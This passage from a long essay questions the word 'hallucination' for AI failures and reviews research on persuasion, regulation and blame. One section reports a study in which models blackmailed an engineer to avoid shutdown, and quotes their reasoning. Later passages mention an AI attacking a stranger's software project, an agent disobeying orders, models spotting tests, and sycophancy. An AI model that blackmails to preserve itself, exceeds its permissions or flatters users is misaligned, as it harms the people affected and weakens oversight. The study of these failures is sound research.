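Later experiments strengthen the case that quantity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After the debaters had practiced against the AI and studied its methods, it still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared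 when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed.

Limiting how much and how fast a chatbot can write might therefore reduce its influence more reliably than checking its facts. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who are among the best human persuaders.

People may disagree about whether that influence is harmful. In the same research, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Some people would call that a benefit, while others might object to a machine persuading strangers to give money, even to a good cause. They could disagree about whether the conversation should have taken place even if they agreed that every sentence in it was accurate.

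### Training aimed at values

If correcting facts leaves so much harm in place, a developer can try to change a model's values directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that, in fictional test scenarios, its models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down.

These were almost purely failures of judgment. In one sample, the model had the facts it needed. It correctly worked out that Kyle, the man in charge of the shutdown, was having an affair and that threatening to expose it would give the model leverage over him. It acknowledged that using this leverage could count as blackmail, but recommended doing so anyway because a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal.

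Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI both behaved well and explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training data was nothing like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, much like the conversation the daughter of the man with dementia needed. A fairly small set of these cut the rate to roughly zero. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

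Other experiments involved training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one test, the two together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

After the training on ethical advice, a sample of the model's reasoning about Kyle starts from the same facts but rejects blackmail as manipulative and concludes that the company is entitled to shut the model down. The training changed how the model weighed the facts, which retrieval and fact-checking are not designed to do.

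The connection with false claims is less clear, because tests of blackmail and sabotage don't measure whether a model would still invent *Pellworth*. Kutasov and colleagues noticed one possible side effect. Models trained on documents about the constitution learned its contents better than models trained on question-and-answer chats, and also did better on a hallucination test. The researchers suggest that chats about unfamiliar material may teach a model that the assistant habitually makes things up. If so, a careless attempt to teach values could increase hallucination.

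The results are also limited evidence about harm. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests improved the scores but not the model's conduct in broader audits. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought the problem nearly solved. Training on ethical advice did improve conduct in the audits. However, Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller models, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations.

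Such a situation arose two months later, when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project even though it had presumably been trained with these methods, which Anthropic had used on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In an assessment of an earlier incident involving the same model, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic also found that biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 showed has become less common in its models over time, which it attributes to changes in training. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's later models likewise attacked far less often than earlier ones. But the later models also recognized much more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain when a model believed it was not being tested.

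## Has the word steered research and regulation?

Giving models documents to answer from made many of them more accurate but also more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer who saw harm as a kind of hallucination might therefore choose this remedy and make the harm worse. Some critics think the word already leads researchers and regulators to pursue accuracy and neglect flattery, manipulation and other harms, because it makes people think of false statements. Supporters of a wider meaning hope that a well-known word will instead bring money and attention to moral failures.

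Both sides are making claims about cause and effect. The best evidence so far concerns something simpler, which is how researchers define the word.

### Three audits of definitions

Maleki and colleagues began with 3,753 search results and kept the 333 works that defined hallucination for language models. They print all 333 definitions, and nearly all describe content that is false, made up, nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. Five mention bias, including one from a health paper about content that can be "inaccurate, incomplete, or biased". Another mentions "fallacious and harmful assertions", which covers harmful assertions only if they are also fallacious. One from a legal article includes chatbots "acting strangely toward users", which would cover Bing's declaration of love. On a generous reading, three more could be added because they refer to inappropriate answers or to advice that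 departs from medical guidelines. That makes ten definitions, or 3%, that could cover failures of value or judgment. The count excludes three others that mention bias only as a source of false output.

Kim and colleagues audited a narrower set of papers before proposing their own definition. They collected text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted the 91 papers by how each defined the word.

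| Definition | Papers | An example that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 32 (35%) | A chatbot cites *Pellworth* without hesitation |
| Any factual error | 36 (40%) | It cites *Pellworth* but says it may be misremembering |
| Unfaithful to a source | 19 (21%) | A summary of a lease adds a clause |
| Inconsistent | 4 (4%) | An answer says the courts have settled a point, then that no court has considered it |

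In a third audit, Venkit and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found shifting definitions and a gap between how researchers define the term and how the people affected experience the problem. Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of respondents preferred the word "fabrication".

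None of the three audits measured how often people merge factual failures with moral ones. The definitions suggest that technical writers seldom do, but the audits could easily have missed some cases. Kim and colleagues had no moral category, so a paper that counted insults as hallucinations would have ended up under one of the four factual headings. Counting definitions also misses anyone who uses the word loosely without defining it, as reporters did with Snap's warning. Venkit and colleagues found that the share of papers that explicitly define the word has fallen since 2021, so this method now covers less of the literature.

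### Misdirection within the narrow meaning

The audits contain better evidence that researchers have treated different factual errors alike. Kim and colleagues closely examined 31 papers whose definitions and methods dealt with both factual error and uncertainty. About 14 of these concluded that fixing the errors required, at least in part, outside knowledge or more training. About ten of the 14 had not tested whether rewording the question or changing the model's settings removed the errors. Some of those researchers may have built a complex remedy for errors that one of these simple changes would have fixed.

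A single label for all wrong answers could have encouraged researchers to skip the test. But the audit can't show that it did, because some may have skipped the test because they had set out to study outside knowledge.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three (95.8%) said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) said that their own work did so. The sample is small, but confusion about the word doesn't seem to explain this wide gap, since nearly all of the researchers accepted the distinction. A new term might not change their practice while the standard tests still give a single score for every kind of wrong answer.

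Some measures combine factual accuracy with something closer to conduct. Müller and colleagues designed a ten-item questionnaire in which users assess a chatbot's factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. In a study of 193 people who tried to provoke hallucinations, factual accuracy scored 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, while freedom from deceptive presentation scored only 0.09. Neither a test of factual accuracy alone nor a single overall score would have shown the lower result. The scores reflect users' impressions, which Müller and colleagues have not yet compared with any objective measure of hallucination.

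The questionnaire by Müller and colleagues shows that a broad "hallucination" scale can reveal a neglected fault if researchers report its parts separately. But the scale barely addresses moral judgment. The advice to shame a father with dementia could score well because it was accurate, logical and frank. The item on correction could even give a sycophantic chatbot a good score, because a user who is wrong may be pleased when the chatbot gives way. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that apparent responsiveness may be accommodation rather than correction.

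### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), three legal scholars at the universities of Glasgow and Sheffield, make the most developed argument that regulators focus on the wrong problem. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that regulators, companies and researchers treat accuracy as the main cure for hallucination, and that pursuing it too single-mindedly can leave other harms in place or make them worse. The paper calls this the "accuracy paradox". The three scholars don't oppose making models more accurate, but they want regulators to give equal weight to trustworthiness, users' independence and the effects on society.

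Part of the argument concerns how people respond to a better product. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, its users check it less, so the errors that remain are more likely to get through. The number of errors that reach someone unnoticed is roughly:

unnoticed errors = number of answers × error rate × share of answers nobody checks

Suppose a housing charity asks a chatbot 1,000 legal questions. The chatbot gets 10% wrong, and the staff check 90% of its answers. If they catch every error in the answers they check, 10 of the 100 wrong answers get through. The charity then buys a better model that gets 2% wrong, and the staff relax and check 20% of the answers. Now 16 of the 20 wrong answers get through. If the staff had kept checking 90%, only 2 would have gotten through.

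These invented numbers illustrate that the paradox requires the unchecked share to grow faster than the error rate falls. Li and colleagues cite research on over-trust but don't estimate how quickly people stop checking, so they establish that the paradox can happen but not that it usually does.

The argument also covers influence that involves no false claim. Li and colleagues describe users who were chatting with ChatGPT about sushi when it suggested they buy a nutrition program and gave a working link. Such a suggestion would pass a fact-check if the product was real and the price accurate, even though the users hadn't asked for it. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. If the engineer was right, the model produced irrelevant text by accident. But the explanation also turned a question about commercial influence into one about a technical error, which is the misdirection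 critics fear. This single remark doesn't show, however, that anyone at OpenAI or any regulator investigated the wrong thing because of it.

Accuracy tests can miss sycophancy because people usually run them by asking each question only once. A model that answers correctly at first may abandon its answer after the user objects twice. Li and colleagues argue that alignment training encourages such reversals by rewarding agreeable replies. Developers could add a user who pushes back to their tests, but that would only catch sycophancy that makes a model say something false.

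The social part of the argument is that accuracy can conflict with equality. Chen argued in earlier work that anti-discrimination law sometimes requires people to ignore accurate information. For example, an employer may know how many patients would prefer a female nurse and still have to disregard it when a man applies for a job on the maternity ward. Li and colleagues also worry that a model rewarded for the standard answer will present contested questions as settled, and that people who get answers from chatbots will stop contributing to the sources chatbots depend on, such as Wikipedia.

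### How much of the paradox is about accuracy

Some of the paradox comes from the definition. Li and colleagues use "hallucination" for output that is fabricated, oversimplified, sycophantic or biased, and their taxonomy includes excessive praise and a "consensus illusion" that hides disagreement. Greater factual accuracy can't eliminate hallucination under this definition, because flattery counts as hallucination. Under the narrow meaning, accurate chatbots can still flatter people, which is true and worth a regulator's attention but isn't a paradox. A regulator who hears that better accuracy reduces hallucination is also more likely to be misled if the word covers flattery.

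Another weak step is the claim by Li and colleagues that pressure for accuracy makes developers polish a model's style, because fluency and confidence are the easiest ways to signal reliability. This confuses being accurate with seeming accurate. A confident tone doesn't raise the score on a test that checks each claim, though it might on a test in which people rate whole answers. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are also evidence against the claim, because the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A strict accuracy requirement would have discouraged some of those methods, although a model could still persuade people with a large number of true claims.

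Stronger evidence that measures to improve accuracy can increase harm comes from the experiments with truthful steering and retrieval, which made several models less safe. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority recommends retrieval, along with confidence thresholds and human review, to reduce hallucinations. A company that adopted only retrieval could end up with a chatbot that was right more often but also gave more dangerous answers. The authority's guidance understandably has a different focus, since its job is to protect personal data, but advice on one failure can affect another.

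### Why regulators care about accuracy

Data protection law can explain the regulators' interest in accuracy without any influence from the word "hallucination". Many of the examples Li and colleagues give come from data protection authorities in Europe and the United Kingdom, which enforce laws requiring organizations to keep personal data accurate. Those requirements predate complaints about chatbots. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has contained one since its adoption in 2016, and the 1995 directive it replaced contained a similar one.

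The law also makes it easier to complain about false statements. Li and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb could base a complaint on the legal duty of accuracy because the statement was false and about an identifiable person. The daughter who received cruel but accurate advice could not make a comparable complaint under that rule, whatever the failure was called.

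Even some data protection authorities look beyond accuracy. Li and colleagues note that Belgium's guidance calls for accurate personal data and, to prevent discrimination, unbiased data in high-risk systems. Only one of the five chapters in the UK consultation they cite examined accuracy. The others covered matters such as people's rights over their data and who is responsible for a model.

Broader official texts separate the failures more clearly. The Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, lists 12 risks. It calls false content "confabulation" and gives "hallucinations" as a colloquial name. It has separate entries for harmful bias, for hateful or violent content, and for abusive content. Another entry covers how people relate to AI systems, including overreliance, which is the central harm in the accuracy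 paradox.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives manipulation more prominence than hallucination. Its safety chapter, meant for the makers of the most capable models, lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tendency to hallucinate appears only in a longer list of model traits to consider, which includes discriminatory bias and conflict with human values as separate items. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, and it separately bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, even if the system says nothing false.

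The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts writes for governments, makes a similar division. Its 2026 edition discusses invented information alongside other reliability problems, such as flawed code, and covers manipulation elsewhere. The first edition, from January 2025, also had a separate section on bias.

These classifications count against the claim that "hallucination" has made officials forget other failures. So does the comparison of Europe and the United States in *Beyond Accuracy*. Li and colleagues find that European law makes accuracy central to compliance, while the United States has a looser patchwork of rules, and they conclude that both leave people exposed to misplaced trust and subtle manipulation. If similar gaps exist under a system that stresses accuracy and one that doesn't, the stress on accuracy can't fully explain them.

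An agency could list 12 risks separately, though, and still spend most of its budget on one. To find out whether regulators do this, someone would have to compare the investigations, fines and staff time they devote to each risk.

The lists also have gaps. The EU code's entry on manipulation covers distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that teaches one woman to shame her father, or helps another hide a debt from her husband, falls outside it. Such failures would be hard to classify even if everyone stopped saying "hallucination", because they are private, involve no false claim and may please the user.

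### Does the word attract money and attention?

The word may not have drawn much attention away from moral failures, and it might even bring some to them. The German Research Foundation is funding the Passau project on "moral hallucinations". The grant shows that the label didn't prevent funding, but not that it helped, since the same proposal might have succeeded under the title "Moral errors in large language models".

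Attention to hallucination has grown. Of the 333 definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected, 282 date from the first nine months of 2023 and only 51 from earlier years. But researchers had already been using the word for decades. The obvious change was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave doctors, lawyers and teachers a reason to write about its mistakes. They might have written just as much if engineers had called those mistakes fabrications.

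The five conferences that Kim and colleagues searched published tens of thousands of papers between 2021 and 2025, but only 91 papers on text had "hallucination" in the title. This suggests that the word hasn't taken over the field. The count is a poor estimate of how much research addressed the problem, because many other papers studied false answers without using the word in their titles.

Some moral failures of AI have already received attention. Researchers who study bias and fairness, for example, have had their own annual conference since 2018. The argument that a well-known word could draw attention to a neglected subject therefore applies better to bad personal advice than to stereotyping.

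There seems to be no published comparison of papers or funding for factual and moral failures that would settle the matter. Counts of search results can't substitute for one, because they vary too much with the query. On the medical database PubMed, Maleki and colleagues found 103 records with one form of their search and 3 with another. On Scopus, a large index of research, they found 1,445 records searching all fields, 483 searching titles, abstracts and introductions, and 49 searching abstracts alone.

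A comparison with moral failures would be even harder. Searching for "hallucination" finds a good share of the work on false answers, but no equivalent term exists for harmful advice. Researchers write about toxicity, safety, sycophancy, manipulation, bias and ethics, and some of those words also have unrelated technical meanings. For example, one of the 91 titles in the audit by Kim and colleagues mentions bias, but it refers to a bias toward certain digits.

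A fair count would start with one pool of papers or grants, chosen without regard to the word. Readers would classify each by the failure it studied, ideally with the titles and the word "hallucination" hidden. They would count work on both kinds of failure in both groups. They would also need figures from before and after researchers began to use the wider meaning, and some estimate of how much harm each failure does, since the more harmful one may deserve more funding.

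A correlation between use of the word and funding would not show that the word attracts money. An experiment could test that. A funding agency could send reviewers the same proposal under two titles, "Moral hallucinations in language models" and "Bad moral advice from language models", and assign the titles at random. If the first version consistently got better scores, that would suggest the word helps attract support.

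The agency would also want to know whether the word had changed the research itself as well as its chances of funding. Researchers drawn in by a familiar word might rely on tools they already know, such as retrieval and fact-checking. Those tools suit the invented court case, but they can make harmful answers more accurate. A second group of reviewers could check for this effect by comparing the methods that applicants proposed under each title.

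## Does the word change what people believe and whom they blame?

Most people meet "hallucination" in a news story or a company's statement, and critics worry more about its effect there than in grant proposals. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025) that the word makes a fault sound like "an unknowable and uncontrollable glitch" and lets companies avoid responsibility. According to The Decoder, the Glasgow philosophers who prefer "bullshit" worry that the word suggests accuracy problems have solutions when they may not.

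Researchers could test these claims by giving two groups the same account of an AI failure and calling it a hallucination for only one group. If the critics are right, the group that reads the word should be more likely to see the failure as an accident and to expect fact-checking to fix it, and should blame the company less.

There is some reason to expect the word "hallucination" to affect blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developers partly based on how much control they thought the developers had over its decision. A word that makes a failure sound uncontrollable could therefore reduce that blame. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the word, either for false answers or for cruel ones. The closest studies change how humanlike a whole description is, and they mostly find small effects or none.

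### Humanlike descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of pairs of imaginary products, such as two tools for diagnosing illness online. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a plain one. People were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. Two of the researchers, Inie and Bender, are critics of humanlike language, so they would not have been inclined to favor this result. But none of the products had failed, and wording might matter more when something has gone wrong and people are deciding whom to blame.

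Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about blame. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into humanlike and plain versions. For example, a humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. US participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. In one set of questions, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

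Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the developer's responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, as a check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. These readers were much more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the articles did not change how they ranked developers' responsibility, so the check doesn't show that the ranking could have detected an effect of wording. A ranking is also a coarse measure, because a reader who already puts the developer first can become somewhat more forgiving without changing the order.

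Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that wording may affect how much responsibility people assign to the company behind a chatbot. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in the hospital and killed one, and rated responsibility from 1 to 100. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. A statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI indicated that the first version led them to hold the company less responsible.

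The average ratings differed in the opposite direction. Students gave the company 72 in the version where the chatbot acted and 69 in the version where it was a tool, while the chatbot's own rating was about 50 in both. Petersen and Almor caution that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings clustered around values such as 0, 50 and 100. The groups were also small. With 57 and 65 students, and ratings that varied this much, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

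Only the first version used the word "error", so the two also differed in more than grammar. A student who thought the company less responsible might have been reacting to that word, which suggests an accident, rather than to the chatbot's place in the sentence. Both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have drawn students' attention back to it.

Stronger framing can change what people believe about a model. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more developed thoughts and emotions to them than other participants did. Videos presenting them as machines or tools changed people's attitudes but not those beliefs. If an entire video presenting models as machines doesn't change these beliefs, replacing "hallucination"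 with a more mechanical noun in one news story may have little effect. Repeated exposure over years could have more, a possibility Hou and colleagues leave open.

### Failing to notice an error

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, September 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A conversational style also weakened people's "negative machine heuristic", the tendency to believe that machines lack human intuition and subjective judgment. Tools for checking the answers helped restore some skepticism.

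These findings are about detecting errors, not about what to call them. A tenant who relies on *Pellworth* because the chatbot writes well doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so no label for the failure can have affected him yet. The study helps explain why confident false answers are dangerous, but its evidence would be just as good if everyone called those answers fabrications.

Snap warned users beforehand that My AI was "prone to hallucination". Such a warning might make people check answers more or less carefully than a warning about "false answers" would. An experimenter could compare the two by showing each warning to a different group and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

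### Testing failures of value

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study that includes a failure of value, though its subject is apologies. It showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the others, the chatbot invents a citation about mindfulness or gets the time of a reservation wrong.

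Participants chose between pairs of apologies. One kind was a bare "I'm sorry", another explained what had caused the problem, and a third acknowledged its emotional impact on Alice. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favored the acknowledgment after the biased career advice. They had no clear preference after the invented citation, which they considered serious.

This suggests that people already respond differently to a stereotype than to a made-up source when they can see what happened. A company that answered a complaint about bias with a technical explanation of hallucination might therefore satisfy nobody. But Ashktorab and colleagues didn't vary the name of the failure or ask how much the company was to blame.

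An experiment that did both could use the *Pellworth* citation and the advice to shame a father with dementia. Each participant would read a short news story about one of these cases, ending with a statement from the company. Half of the statements would say "Our chatbot hallucinated" and half "Our chatbot produced this answer." The second wording has to be very plain. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that AI makes "mistakes" or can "make up" facts, so using either phrase would mean comparing two humanlike descriptions.

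Participants would then rate how accidental the failure was, how likely better fact-checking was to prevent a repeat, and how responsible the company, the chatbot and the user each were. To find out whether the word excuses the company more when the failure is one of value, the researchers would calculate:

extra effect = (change in blame for the cruel advice) − (change in blame for the false citation)

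Each change is the company's average rating with "hallucinated" minus its average with the plain wording. If the word lowered the rating from 70 to 66 for the citation and from 80 to 70 for the advice, the changes would be −4 and −10, and the extra effect for the advice would be −6 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 460 people for each of the four stories, or more than 1,800 in all, if ratings varied as much as they did in the Dr. A.I. study.

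The result might surprise the critics, because readers could blame a company more if it said that its chatbot "hallucinated" accurate, cruel advice. They could find the claim absurd and see it as an evasion. The researchers should therefore ask participants whether they accept the word as a description of what the chatbot did.

### A senator and a restaurant

People harmed by an AI failure don't always accept the word "hallucination" for it. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google offers to software developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation and dated it to a campaign that never took place. At a Senate hearing that month, a Google executive had described hallucinations as a known problem that the company was working to reduce. Blackburn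 replied that this was not a harmless "hallucination" but an act of defamation.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said it had never intended consumers to ask the model factual questions. Developers could still get it in other ways. Gemma's invented allegation about Blackburn was an epistemic failure, so Google used "hallucination" correctly in the narrow sense. Blackburn objected that the word left out the damage to her reputation. She also alleged that Google's AI was biased against conservatives. Her reaction is poor evidence about ordinary readers, because she was both the injured party and a politician with a wider complaint against Google. But it shows that calling a fault a hallucination doesn't always excuse the company, even when the word is accurate.

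Chinese lawyers have considered whether "hallucination" excuses a company. *Some AI Users Are Misled by "Hallucinations"* (*Legal Daily* 法治日报, 2026) describes a customer in Zhenjiang who asked an AI app to book a restaurant on May 18, 2026. The app confirmed the time and the number of diners, and told the customer to mention the app's name at the door. The restaurant had no booking and did not accept any made through AI apps. The company's customer service said the app could not send information to restaurants.

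The newspaper also describes what it calls China's first infringement case over an AI hallucination. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university's campuses, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing. The user sued the company behind the chatbot, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, finding that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company was not at fault.

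The decision depended on fault, so it doesn't prove that the word protects companies. Tao Qian, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told *Legal Daily* that Chinese law treats a chatbot as a service, not a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but a chatbot's provider is liable only if it was at fault, for example because it neglected a legal duty or failed to take reasonable care. The same test would apply if the output were called an "error" or a "fabrication".

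Tao's colleague Zhang Linghan said that a platform cannot escape liability just by citing "AI hallucination". Zhang thinks the excuse fails if the platform did not take proper care or led users to rely on it unreasonably. The restaurant app's excuse could fail on both counts, because its maker knew it couldn't make bookings and the app told the customer to turn up. When the newspaper's reporter later tried the same app, it said that it could not book directly but could explain how to. Stating the app's limits had fixed the problem, without any need to check facts about restaurants.

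Warning users about "hallucinations" could still help a company in court. Tao thinks platforms should mention possible hallucinations in their user agreements, and a company could cite such a notice as evidence of care. But the diner needed to know that the app had no way to contact the restaurant, and a general notice wouldn't have included that.

### When the model gets the blame

Some of the critics' own reasoning also counts against harsher words. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that people who attribute agency to programs may shift blame away from the programmers and users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a crash that people blame on a self-driving car's "poor judgment" when the developers, the company or the operators are responsible. By the same reasoning, "the chatbot lied"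 could protect a company better than "the chatbot hallucinated", because lying requires a motive, which makes the chatbot sound responsible.

People readily blame an AI that seems to make its own choices. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts, a failure of judgment that involved no false claim. On average, participants gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They rated only the user and the AI, so the scores don't show whether they also blamed the AI's maker.

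People can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. Both scores can go up when people rate each party separately, as in the Dr. A.I. study. But if they have to rank the parties or divide 100% of the blame among them, one party can move up only if another moves down, so researchers will find a shift even among people who want to blame everyone more.

The law can also treat a system as an agent while holding the company responsible. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) compares developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies might point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability if liability depends mainly on culpability. It quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who hold that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI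 one. Under that rule, Replit could accept that its agent had disobeyed an order and still be responsible for selling it.

Juries have to divide blame, but they can't assign any to an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets the blame that people would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a loss of data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault.

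In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. In the second, that fault moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

Even a small shift in blame can cost a victim money. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user and 20% to the AI. When told to leave out the AI, the juror moves 15 of the AI's 20 percentage points to the company and 5 to the victim. Most US states would reduce the victim's compensation in proportion, to $95,000. A few still apply the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

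When fault shifts to the user, the victim can also lose money if the user can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest *joint and several liability* for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the whole $95,000 from the company, even though the company is 75% at fault. The study didn't test whether more jurors would blame the AI if it were said to have "lied" rather than "hallucinated". If they would, the victim could lose money as a result.
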